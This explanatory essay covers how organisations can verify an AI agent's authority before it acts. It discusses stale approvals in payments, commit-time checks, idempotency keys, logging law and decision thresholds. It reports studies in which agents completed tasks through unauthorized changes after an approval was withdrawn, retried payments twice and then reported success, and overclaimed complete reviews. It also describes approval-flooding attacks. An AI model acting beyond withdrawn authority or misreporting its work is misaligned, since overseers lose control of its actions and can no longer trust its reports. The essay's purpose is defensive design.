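Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily help them block an agent's overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting answered about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people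 who judged every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

An attacker can also cause fatigue by flooding the user with requests. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against a simulated person with assumed error rates. The shop could ask Alice only about large refunds, but an agent might then split a large refund into small ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting a payment always worked unless the gateway also limited the total.

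### A $42,000 payment in the queue

Even an approver who reads and understands everything relies on the facts at the time of approval, and those facts may change before the agent acts. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program with an administrator's powers checks that a user may write to a file, and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, so the program writes to that instead.

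AI agents can leave a much longer gap between the check and the action, because they may plan, call other tools or wait for someone in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the two steps into one tool where possible, so that the agent cannot pause between them.

Muro, in *After ‘Allow’*, describes a payment with a gap of five minutes. With clock times added, it runs as follows:

- **10:00.** A purchasing agent prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the purchase order, the company has approved the supplier and verified its bank account, and the amount is within the agent's authority. The policy check returns "allow", and the payment joins a queue.
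- **10:03.** The company puts the supplier under fraud review.
- **10:05.** The payment reaches the front of the queue.

Nobody made a mistake at 10:00, and any signature on the approval is still valid at 10:05. Adding the fraud status to the context that a proof binds would not help, because the proof would still describe the status at 10:00.

Muro points out that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. The supplier could replace its chief executive, move its headquarters and adopt a new brand without affecting the payment, while a single fraud flag could stop it. Some facts, such as the approval of the purchase order, may only need to be true when the company makes its decision. Others must stay true until the company sends the money. The company therefore needs to record which facts the "allow" depended on and how long each must stay true.

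The usual remedies would affect this payment in different ways:

| Remedy | Would it stop the payment at 10:05? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Only if the approval lasts less than five minutes | Honest payments fail if they wait too long in the queue |
| Single-use approval | No, because this is its first use | The payment system needs a lasting record of used approvals |
| Revocation list | Only if somebody has listed this approval and the payment system reads the latest list | Each payment needs a lookup, or relies on an older copy of the list |
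| Age limit on evidence | Yes, if the fraud status can be at most one minute old and the new lookup finds the review | More lookups, and delays when the fraud system is down |
| Final check at the moment of payment | Yes, if the check includes the fraud status | The fraud and payment systems have to coordinate |

A short expiry limits how long a change can go unnoticed, but it doesn't detect the change. If the payment had left the queue at 10:04, an approval lasting four and a half minutes would have let it through. With a revocation list, somebody has to know which pending approvals depended on the supplier's status, because the company flagged the supplier, not the approval. An age limit reduces the gap to a minute, which may be acceptable for a routine invoice but leaves time for an automated system to make many payments.

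### Checking at the moment of commitment

A final check ensures that an approval still covers a payment only if the check and the payment happen in one indivisible step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) changed a database between a last-minute check and the write that relied on it. The system made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

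*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, first published in July and later revised) develops this into a general rule called commit-time authorization. It starts from 17 security advisories about fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, something had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. The advisories show that both problems occur in real products, but not how often, and 13 of them concern a single product.

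Under commit-time authorization, the service that makes a change must confirm, in the same step, that at least one complete justification for it is still valid. For the supplier payment, a justification could consist of:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts it relied on, such as a clear fraud status
- any steps that had to finish first, such as a second manager's review
- a match between this payment and the one approved
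- a route that is still open, meaning that nobody has cancelled the task

All the parts that a program checks must belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves a payment under version 7 of a contract. The contract then changes, and a second manager approves the payment under version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checked each part separately could combine the first manager's approval, which is still in force, with the current contract version from the second manager's approval. It could then make the payment even though no approval in force covers version 8.

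Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost authority. Five models carried out 18 tasks, such as updating a ticket, under instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, somebody withdrew the approval or changed a fact it relied on. Without a final check, the agents completed this many tasks through unauthorized changes:

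| Model | No signal of the change | Automatic notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT regularly used the status tool to look for changes. Even a careful agent can miss a withdrawal that comes after it last checks, so the service itself has to make the final check. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.

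In a second experiment, agents fixed software bugs and published the results. After somebody silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system, a service without the final check still accepted all 12 publications from GPT, Fable and Sonnet. As designed, a service with the check refused all 12, but accepted all 12 when the permission was in force. In 11 of the 12 refused cases, the agents published to a separately approved test system instead, as their instructions allowed. So a refusal need not end the job if the agent has another authorized option.

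### What a final check costs

A payment system can't easily lock a fraud record that belongs to another system. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The service that holds the approval issues the reservation, and the payment system uses it up in the same step as the payment. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if somebody withdraws the approval. Immediate revocation would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a joint commitment by both systems.

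The delay is small. Checking and using a reservation took about 50 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker took on average less than 1 millisecond longer than a simpler one. Legitimate requests fail more often when systems are busy. When 16 workers in one program sent requests at once, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit, although about 99% finished within one second. When all 16 tried to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change made their approvals out of date, so a longer time limit would not have helped them.

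Honest requests can also fail because the check is too broad. Zheng and colleagues compared checks that refuse an action if anything in the record has changed with narrower checks that cover only the conditions the action depends on. In tests with 1,600 harmless changes, the whole-record checks blocked 80% of the actions and the narrower checks blocked none. Both prevented every unsafe write that the conditions covered, but the narrower checks missed all five of the hazards tested that the conditions didn't cover. In the supplier example, a whole-record check would stop the payment if the supplier had appointed a new chief executive, but a check for fraud reviews alone would allow it even if the supplier's bank account had changed.

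The software that served the record, not the agent, should supply the version number for such a check. Some small models wrote down a different number from the one they had seen, and occasionally that number matched the new version, so the check let an unsafe change through.

A final check may also get no answer, for example because the fraud system is down at 10:05. Muro recommends deciding in advance whether to pay, wait, refuse or ask a person, so that the agent doesn't have to improvise. With $42,000 at stake, paying the invoice late is probably better than paying a fraudster, but a hospital ordering urgent supplies might choose differently.

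### When a payment request times out

Suppose the supplier is cleared, and the payment system sends the $42,000 request to the bank but receives no reply. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, the request may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded although the sender can't see that yet. Trying again is right if the request failed, but can pay the supplier twice in the other two cases.

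Looking up the payment before retrying only sometimes prevents a duplicate. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults such as lost replies. When a lookup could show that the action had succeeded, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%. Li proves that no method based only on lookups can prevent duplicates without a known limit on how long a request may take. Until the payment appears, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty record whether the request has failed or is still in progress.

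A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same payment. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeat. In Li's tests, offering keys for every action cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The rest came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Waiting before a retry can also work, but when delays were unpredictable, even waiting an hour worked less well than using keys. The agents rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

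*The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that services keep keys only for a limited time, so a very late retry can still cause a second payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the shopping protocol ACP required keys in its ordinary web interface but not in its interface for agents' tools.

Single-use approvals alone do not prevent an action from being carried out twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again, receives a new single-use token, and repeats the transfer. The user pays $1,000 in total. The same could happen with Alice's refund if the approvals system issued a new number after a timeout instead of reusing 5531. Xu and colleagues therefore attach the limit to the user's confirmation, so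 that every retry draws on the same record and uses the same key.

The system also mustn't treat a timeout as proof of failure. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes keeping the approval reserved until a query or a retry with the same identifier establishes what happened. If the bank never responds, the approval could stay reserved indefinitely, and an honest supplier might have to wait for its money.

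## What records and proofs do laws, standards and AI developers require?

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. Existing rules require three different things: keeping records, making later changes to those records detectable, or checking the conditions before an action goes ahead. For order 81, a record-keeping rule would leave an auditor a log to read, and an integrity rule would help show whether the shop had edited it. Only a rule that requires checking first could stop a refund that Alice never approved.

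### Keeping records: the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI. The term covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. An agent that decides who keeps a welfare benefit is probably high-risk, while the shop's complaints agent probably isn't.

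Three articles deal with logs. They divide the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Who | Duty | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
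| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | The same |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and regulators can demand to see a provider's logs.

Article 12 defines what logs must contain by their purpose. They must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and they must let the provider and the deployer monitor how it works in practice. Within those aims, the provider largely chooses which events to record. The article doesn't expressly require a record of who authorized an action, and an entry in which the agent itself wrote "approval verified" could count as a logged event.

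The three articles also don't require anything like a hash chain. The Act imposes a general duty to secure high-risk systems against outside attackers, but that is little help if the deployer edits its own log.

The minimum period is also short. If an auditor asks about a decision seven months after it was made, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the record, unless the system's purpose called for keeping it longer. Some subpostmasters convicted on Horizon's figures needed records that were many years old.

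The Act is much more precise about remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. The logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Another article forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This confirmation is a true precondition, but the deployer doesn't have to show anyone the record of it before acting. A name in a log is also weaker evidence than that person's signature.

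None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains all three articles will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, and explains that the delay is meant to allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins.

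### Making changes detectable: SEC rule 17a-4

American stockbrokers have worked under a stricter rule for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep specified business records, typically for three or six years. When SEC (1997) allowed electronic storage, it required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, such as a write-once optical disc. If the shop had to store its refund log this way, nobody could later change "$1,200" to "$120".

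In 2022 the SEC kept that option and added another, which lets a broker use ordinary storage if the system keeps a complete audit trail. According to FINRA (2022), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, the trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made the change. The SEC set 3 May 2023 as the compliance date. Its test for the system is whether somebody can recreate the original record after a change. An employee could still change "$1,200" to "$120", but an examiner could recover both figures and see when the change happened.

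The rule requires brokers to protect the integrity of their records but doesn't dictate how. A compliant system could use a Merkle tree or a well-protected database. Brokers don't have to give anyone outside the firm a copy of a hash, so a broker that controls the whole system might be able to forge the audit trail along with the records. Inspection and punishment are mostly what deter such forgery. The 2022 changes also ended the requirement that brokers notify their regulator before they start using an electronic system.

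An archive also misses any business conducted outside the channels it captures. In December 2021 the SEC fined a J.P. Morgan brokerage $125 million because its staff, including senior managers, had discussed business on WhatsApp and by personal text and email, and the firm had not kept the messages. An AI agent's log may similarly miss some of its actions if the agent can act through a channel that the log doesn't cover.

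### Checking before the action

Some financial rules also require a check before an action. SEC rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to a stock exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like errors. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a customer's assurance that an order is within its limit is not enough.

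Knight Capital was the first company punished under this rule. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate controls at the last point before its orders went to the exchanges. A complete log of the orders would have helped investigators but would not have prevented the loss.

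The limits in this rule are easier to check than Alice's approval. The broker already knows its customer's credit limit and can do the arithmetic, while the payments service needs evidence of an approval given inside another company.

European payment law comes closer to that problem. It requires the payer's confirmation code to match the amount and payee. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the payment company must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, a record that somebody used her card or app doesn't necessarily prove that she authorized the payment. Lawmakers wrote this rule to deal with theft, but it also fits a customer who has given her banking password to an AI agent. A business can give up this protection by contract, so the shop in the refund example may not have it.

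These rules apply to automated orders and payments generally, including those made by a company's AI agent. But they cover only their own sectors, so there may be no equivalent rules for an agent that deletes a customer's account or orders office chairs.

### What official bodies propose for agents

Governments have started to address agents directly, but so far mostly through guidance. In February 2026 a cybersecurity centre at NIST published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The centre proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. It also asks for comments on all three demands, including how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action back to the person who authorized it. The concept paper can shape later standards, but it isn't binding, and neither are the drafts that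 individuals have submitted to the IETF.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives more practical guidance in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it covers checks made before an agent acts. It recommends that companies limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make particular people responsible for the agent, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much to review its requests properly.

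An Australian parliamentary committee on AI addressed liability in its final report of 24 November 2026. Recommendation 22, as summarised in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026), is that when an agent does a task that a person or company would otherwise be responsible for, the law must be able to hold that person or company accountable. This recommendation to the government doesn't specify any record or proof, but it would give companies a reason to keep good evidence. A company that is responsible for whatever its agent does can't blame the agent in court, so it will want better evidence than the agent's own account of what happened.

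Neely points to a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow as the standard to build to. An agent had permission to make refunds of less than $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system blocked a $40 one regardless of the model's output. The demonstration shows that software outside the model can enforce a limit. It is a weaker test than the refund on order 81, because the $18 refund needed no approval, so the agent did not have to prove anything.

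The draft by Bucci and Lu raises a problem that a binding rule would have to settle. A principal may withdraw authority just as an agent is using it, and no system can fully prevent this. Bucci and Lu want organisations to decide in advance whether an action already under way may finish, and how to record the outcome. Otherwise, the shop and the payments service could both have accurate logs of the same minute and still disagree about whether the refund was allowed.

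### What developers tell their models

AI companies have also written rules about authority for their models. Anthropic's rules give Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. If the complaints agent runs on Claude, the shop is the operator and the customer may be the user. Claude should treat everything else it reads, including documents, search results and the output of its own subagents, as information. If a customer forwards an email that contains the sentence "refund this order now", Claude should take note of it but not treat it as a command.

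The constitution also says that if another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved. For order 81, this is the distinction between a self-report and evidence. Authority also can't grow as it passes down the chain, and a shop can't give its customers more trust than Anthropic gives the shop. These limits are the same idea as attenuation.

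Claude should be more suspicious of some unverified messages than others. If a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it trusts the user. But if the text asks Claude to be more careful, Claude can follow it without verifying the source, because it would follow the same request from a user. This saves effort when a forgery would do little harm, but some forged requests for caution could do real damage, such as when a competitor persuades a shop's agent to hold every refund for review.

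OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but a message that has authority can give them some. The shop could tell its agent to act on whatever the approvals system returns. That may be sensible, but it makes the approvals system a trust root, so anyone who can write to that system can instruct the agent.

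Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026. It puts human control above finishing a task, so a model should fail rather than work around a rule. An agent that followed the draft would leave the customer without her $120 if it couldn't get Alice's approval. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

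Rules like these can prevent many bad requests, but some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested still asked for actions on invalid approvals. The payments service can't use the rules as evidence, because it receives only a request, and an agent that ignored its instructions could send the same one. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, a member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, objects that the constitution treats safety as "directions to the model, as opposed to assurances to users".

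Anthropic also sells a tool that gives people outside the model something to check. *Claude Approvals* describes a check for GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. A team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of its code, and where Claude may approve. When somebody proposes a change, the tool applies the strictest relevant rule and counts the approvals. It reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a proposed change can't pass by rewriting the rules. The tool doesn't check whether the approvers read the code.

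### The case against stricter duties

Cost is the most common objection to stricter duties. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus as an attempt to simplify the AI Act and reduce the burden of regulation. The main expenses are connecting old systems, deciding who may approve what, and testing that it all works, while the computing itself is cheap. Smarsh, a company that sells record archives, reports in its brief *What Does the SEC 17a-4 Regulatory Recordkeeping Update Mean for You?* that when the SEC proposed its audit-trail option, the lawyer Anthony Diana expected firms to need time to analyse and test their systems.

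Neely makes a good argument for matching record-keeping duties to the stakes. He thinks an ordinary chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, and that formal records of its authority would be "governance theatre". In his view, they become necessary when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. That is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out agents that delete files or disclose private data, which can do as much harm.

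Privacy is a harder problem, because the details that make a log useful are often personal. A full record of the refund would include the customer's emails and perhaps her home address. It would also show how many seconds Alice spent on each approval, which could help an auditor spot careless approvals but would let the shop monitor her all day. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which is difficult when a log allows only additions.

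The usual compromise is to put a hash in the permanent log and keep the text somewhere else, where the shop can delete it. But if a record contains only an order number and an amount, someone could hash every likely combination until one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided that the shop keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the text. Once both are deleted, nobody can learn what the record contained, including an auditor with a good reason to ask. The shop therefore has to decide how long to keep the evidence after the transaction.

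The last objection is that companies may produce records that satisfy a rule without informing anyone. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post from a software company, complains that almost every AI governance document promises to keep "a human in the loop", which is easy to write but in practice usually means that a person clicks "yes". If a rule required a record of every approval, the records would include clicks from people who had stopped reading the requests.

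A precise rule is much harder to satisfy with a large file that nobody can use than a vague requirement to log "events relevant for" monitoring. An inspector can test whether a broker's system recreates a deleted record, and can see at once whether a face-recognition log names the people who verified a match. But precise rules also draw criticism. Smarsh quotes Melissa MacGregor, a lawyer at the securities industry's trade association, who complained that the SEC's proposed audit trail was not "technology neutral" and would make it harder for firms to adopt better methods later. A rule can avoid some of this problem by specifying what an outsider must be able to check and letting the company choose how to make that possible.

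## How much evidence is enough, and what can it not show?

How much evidence an action needs depends on what the shop gains from it if the precondition holds and what it loses if it doesn't. Many of the complaints agent's jobs, such as labelling emails and moving old files, are hardly worth checking. Asking Alice to sign for each one would cost the shop more than the occasional mistake.

### A threshold for acting

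Let p be the probability that the condition holds. Acting gains B if it does and loses L if it doesn't, and doing nothing counts as zero. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L. This is more than zero only when

p > L/(L + B)

Doctors have used the same rule since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Some legal theorists apply the rule to verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court needs a probability of guilt above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil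 case, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose the agent reports that Alice approved clearing out a folder of photographs from old complaints. For such a request, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask first, contrasts moving the files to the Trash, where anyone can restore them for 30 days, with deleting them permanently.

If Alice never approved the move to the Trash, somebody has to spend a few minutes restoring the folder. Suppose this loss (L) is about equal to the benefit of a tidy folder (B). The threshold is then about 50%. Permanent deletion has the same small benefit, but the photographs may be the shop's only evidence in a dispute, and few customers will have kept copies. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the threshold is 99.9%.

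The evidence has to raise the probability from wherever it starts to the threshold. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio it needs is L/B divided by the starting odds:

| Chance that Alice approved, before any evidence | Ratio needed to move the files to the Trash | Ratio needed to delete them permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8,991 |
| 40% | 1.5 | about 1,500 |
| 90% | None | 111 |
| 99% | None | about 10 |

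If the chance that Alice approved is 40% before counting the agent's report, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, the best case for claims of a complete review in OverclaimBench, the chance rises to 56%. That is high enough for moving something to the Trash but far too low for deleting it permanently.

Twelve independent reports of that quality would justify the deletion, but asking the same agent twelve times would not. Legal Probabilism gives a similar example of two security cameras pointing the same way. If one of them films a passer-by who looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so the second recording adds little.

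An action with several preconditions needs more evidence for each than an action with only one. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* about voice assistants, which should act only if a command was meant for them, came from someone entitled to give it and reached them correctly. If the five preconditions for the refund on order 81 are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, there is only a 77% chance that all five hold.

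Sometimes an agent shouldn't act even if a check confirms that its condition is met. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a customer's address 60 days ago and is 72% confident in it. The agent might reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but not a valuable item. Suppose the 72% figure is accurate, the agent can make a check that is right nine times in ten, and not sending the item costs $20. If the check confirms the address, there is still a 4% chance that the address is wrong. For an item worth more than about $480, the expected loss from sending it then exceeds $20, so the agent should hold it back whatever the check shows. The check would waste money because neither result could change the decision.

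### Problems with the losses

The formula needs a figure for L, but people often have only a vague idea of it, and AI models don't estimate it reliably either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) looked at 27 software flaws that Anthropic's model had found and that later received official identifiers. The model had rated eight of them "Critical", but only one kept that rating after outside review. One of the others could be exploited only by an attacker who already held a privileged internal credential. The damage depended on how people used the software, which the model couldn't determine from the code.

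Doctors rarely calculate a threshold either, and Djulbegovic and colleagues report that calculated thresholds have seemed implausibly far from what doctors do in practice. But doctors' instincts follow the same pattern. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

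A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. With a 56% chance that Alice approved, the shop should act only if the loss is less than about 1.3 times the gain, so it shouldn't act whether the photographs are worth 50 times the gain or 5,000 times.

I find the second problem more serious, which is that the losses may fall on someone else.

 

Suppose the agent reports that a customer wants her account closed. Closing it saves the shop $5. If the report is false, the shop spends $5 fixing the mistake and the customer loses $500 in store credit. The shop would need to be only 50% sure of the report if it counted just its own loss, but about 99% sure if it also counted hers. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the threshold for medical treatment according to how much each patient minds the harms, but nobody has asked this customer how much she would mind losing her credit. The shop shouldn't set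 the threshold alone when it bears so little of the loss.

The harm from small actions can also add up. If the shop has three backups of its records, deleting one or two does little harm, but deleting the last one destroys the records, even though it looks exactly like the other deletions. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a ledger that keeps a running total of the estimated risk of an agent's actions and requires more caution once the total passes a budget.

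The threshold can change people's behaviour too. If the payments service starts paying every refund under $20 on the agent's report alone, more people will make false claims for $19, and the agent's reports will become less accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow makes the related point that the law deters less when courts demand stronger evidence.

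Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that a high probability is enough by itself. In a well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them have paid. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis. An agent whose reports are right 99.9% of the time raises the same difficulty. Its record may justify paying a refund, but if it closes a customer's account, that customer has no way to rebut a statistic about other customers.

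### What resists proof

Some preconditions, most commonly those about facts outside the computer, are hard to prove however much the shop spends. If a television advert includes the words "order more milk", a voice assistant may place the order, and a signed log will accurately record a command that nobody in the house gave. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which an audio model chose the right tool in at least 96% of ordinary cases, but stayed silent in only 1% of cases where the wrong person spoke the command. In their own tests, a separate check on whether to act cut the share of overheard remarks that the agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. Better evidence helped, but it was still limited by the quality of the microphone and the software that judged who was speaking, and a customer's photograph of a broken vase has the same kind of limit.

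Vague conditions are difficult for a different reason, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the condition holds. Pochampally asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, ask or refuse in 156 situations, and all three agreed on only 79. A shop can replace "emergency" with something measurable, such as a medicine fridge that stays above 8°C for 20 minutes, and use thermometer readings as evidence. But a power cut that will ruin the medicine in two hours is also an emergency, and it doesn't meet the rule until the fridge has been too warm for 20 minutes.

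It is also hard to prove that something has not happened. The payments service can show that it has not paid order 81 before, but the customer may already have recovered her $120 through her card company. No number of inclusion proofs can rule that out. The service can refuse approvals that nobody has logged, but that won't detect a refund from a company that doesn't use the log.

Finally, a check can pass without testing anything that matters. To show that a high score can mean very little, Pochampally wrote a three-line program after seeing the test. It decided whether an agent should act by looking for certain words, such as risky-sounding ones, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten AI models did. But when one important fact changed, such as whether the agent could undo the action, the program's decision changed in only 9 of 48 cases. A shop can test its own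 checks for this problem by taking a request that passes, changing one fact that should make it fail, and running the check again.

### Every check ends somewhere

When the payments service relies on Alice's signature, it also relies on her key, the shop's record of whose key it is, the software that checks the signature and the chip that runs the software. Someone could ask for proof that each of these can be trusted, then for proof that the source of that proof can be trusted, and so on without end. A sceptic might conclude that verification achieves nothing.

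Trust roots do fail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw that could have let Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that is supposed to verify everything else, run unverified firmware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that had been proved correct with Lean, a tool for checking proofs, and reports a memory error later found in the software that Lean programs run on.

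People also have to check that a proof establishes the right claim. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and working code all match, so somebody has to read the formal statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

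The sceptic is right that verification shifts trust to something else without removing the need for it, but some things deserve more trust than others. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone could misuse Alice's key to approve a request she had not approved. Her signature then has a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000. No mathematics later in the process can raise that limit, but it is far higher than 1.9.

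Shifting trust from the delegate to a new root is worthwhile when the root is less likely to fail and has less to gain from a false answer. It helps if the root is small enough for people to inspect. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a proof checker is worth trusting because it is a small amount of code that people have verified. It doesn't matter how many mistakes an AI model makes in writing a proof, since the checker will reject invalid proofs. However, many decisions may then depend on the same root. A false report from one agent might cost the shop $120, while a flaw in a widely used chip could undermine every attestation that relies on it.

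The check also has to cost less than the mistakes it prevents. If one in ten $120 refund requests is false, a perfect check saves an average of $12 per request. That easily covers the cost of checking a signature, but perhaps not half an hour of a manager's time. An attested computer that adds about $130 to the shop's monthly bill has to stop slightly more than one false refund a month to pay for itself.

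Verifying the checkers themselves used to take an enormous amount of work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. No person could read that much, but someone who trusts Rocq only needs to read the statements it checked.

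This is good evidence that software is becoming easier to verify, including software that checks signatures and logs. The evidence is indirect, because most of these libraries do other jobs, such as decoding images. The proofs cover only simple programs in a simulated system, and only stated properties, inputs and assumptions. For example, a proof that a refund checker never crashes wouldn't show that it rejects a forged approval. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything real users will do.

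### When proof is unavailable and delay does harm

At 02:00 the shop's agent notices a $900 order from a long-standing customer's account, going to an address she has never used. A thief may have placed it, and the agent can't prove who did before the courier collects the order at 02:30. It could ask someone, take a step the shop can reverse, or act under a rule the shop agreed to beforehand.

Asking is the best choice if somebody can answer in time. Being able to ask raises the shop's threshold for acting alone, because acting on a guess now has to be better than asking. Latif and colleagues show that if asking reduces the payoff by k and always settles the matter, the agent should act without asking only when p is at least 1 − k/(B + L). In the Trash example, the threshold rises from 50% to 75% if k is half the gain.

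The agent should usually ask early and keep working while it waits. In one example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask immediately if interrupting a person causes little disruption, but to ask only after six failed searches if it is very disruptive.

The agent may get no answer, because the customer and Alice are both asleep. Even an answer may not settle the question. When Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to agents' questions, 97.5% of the simple requests for permission led to the action, but only a third of the questions about timing did. Agents may also not ask at all. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when it was judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it had to do the task itself. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, a shop that wants its agent to ask should build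 that requirement into the tool.

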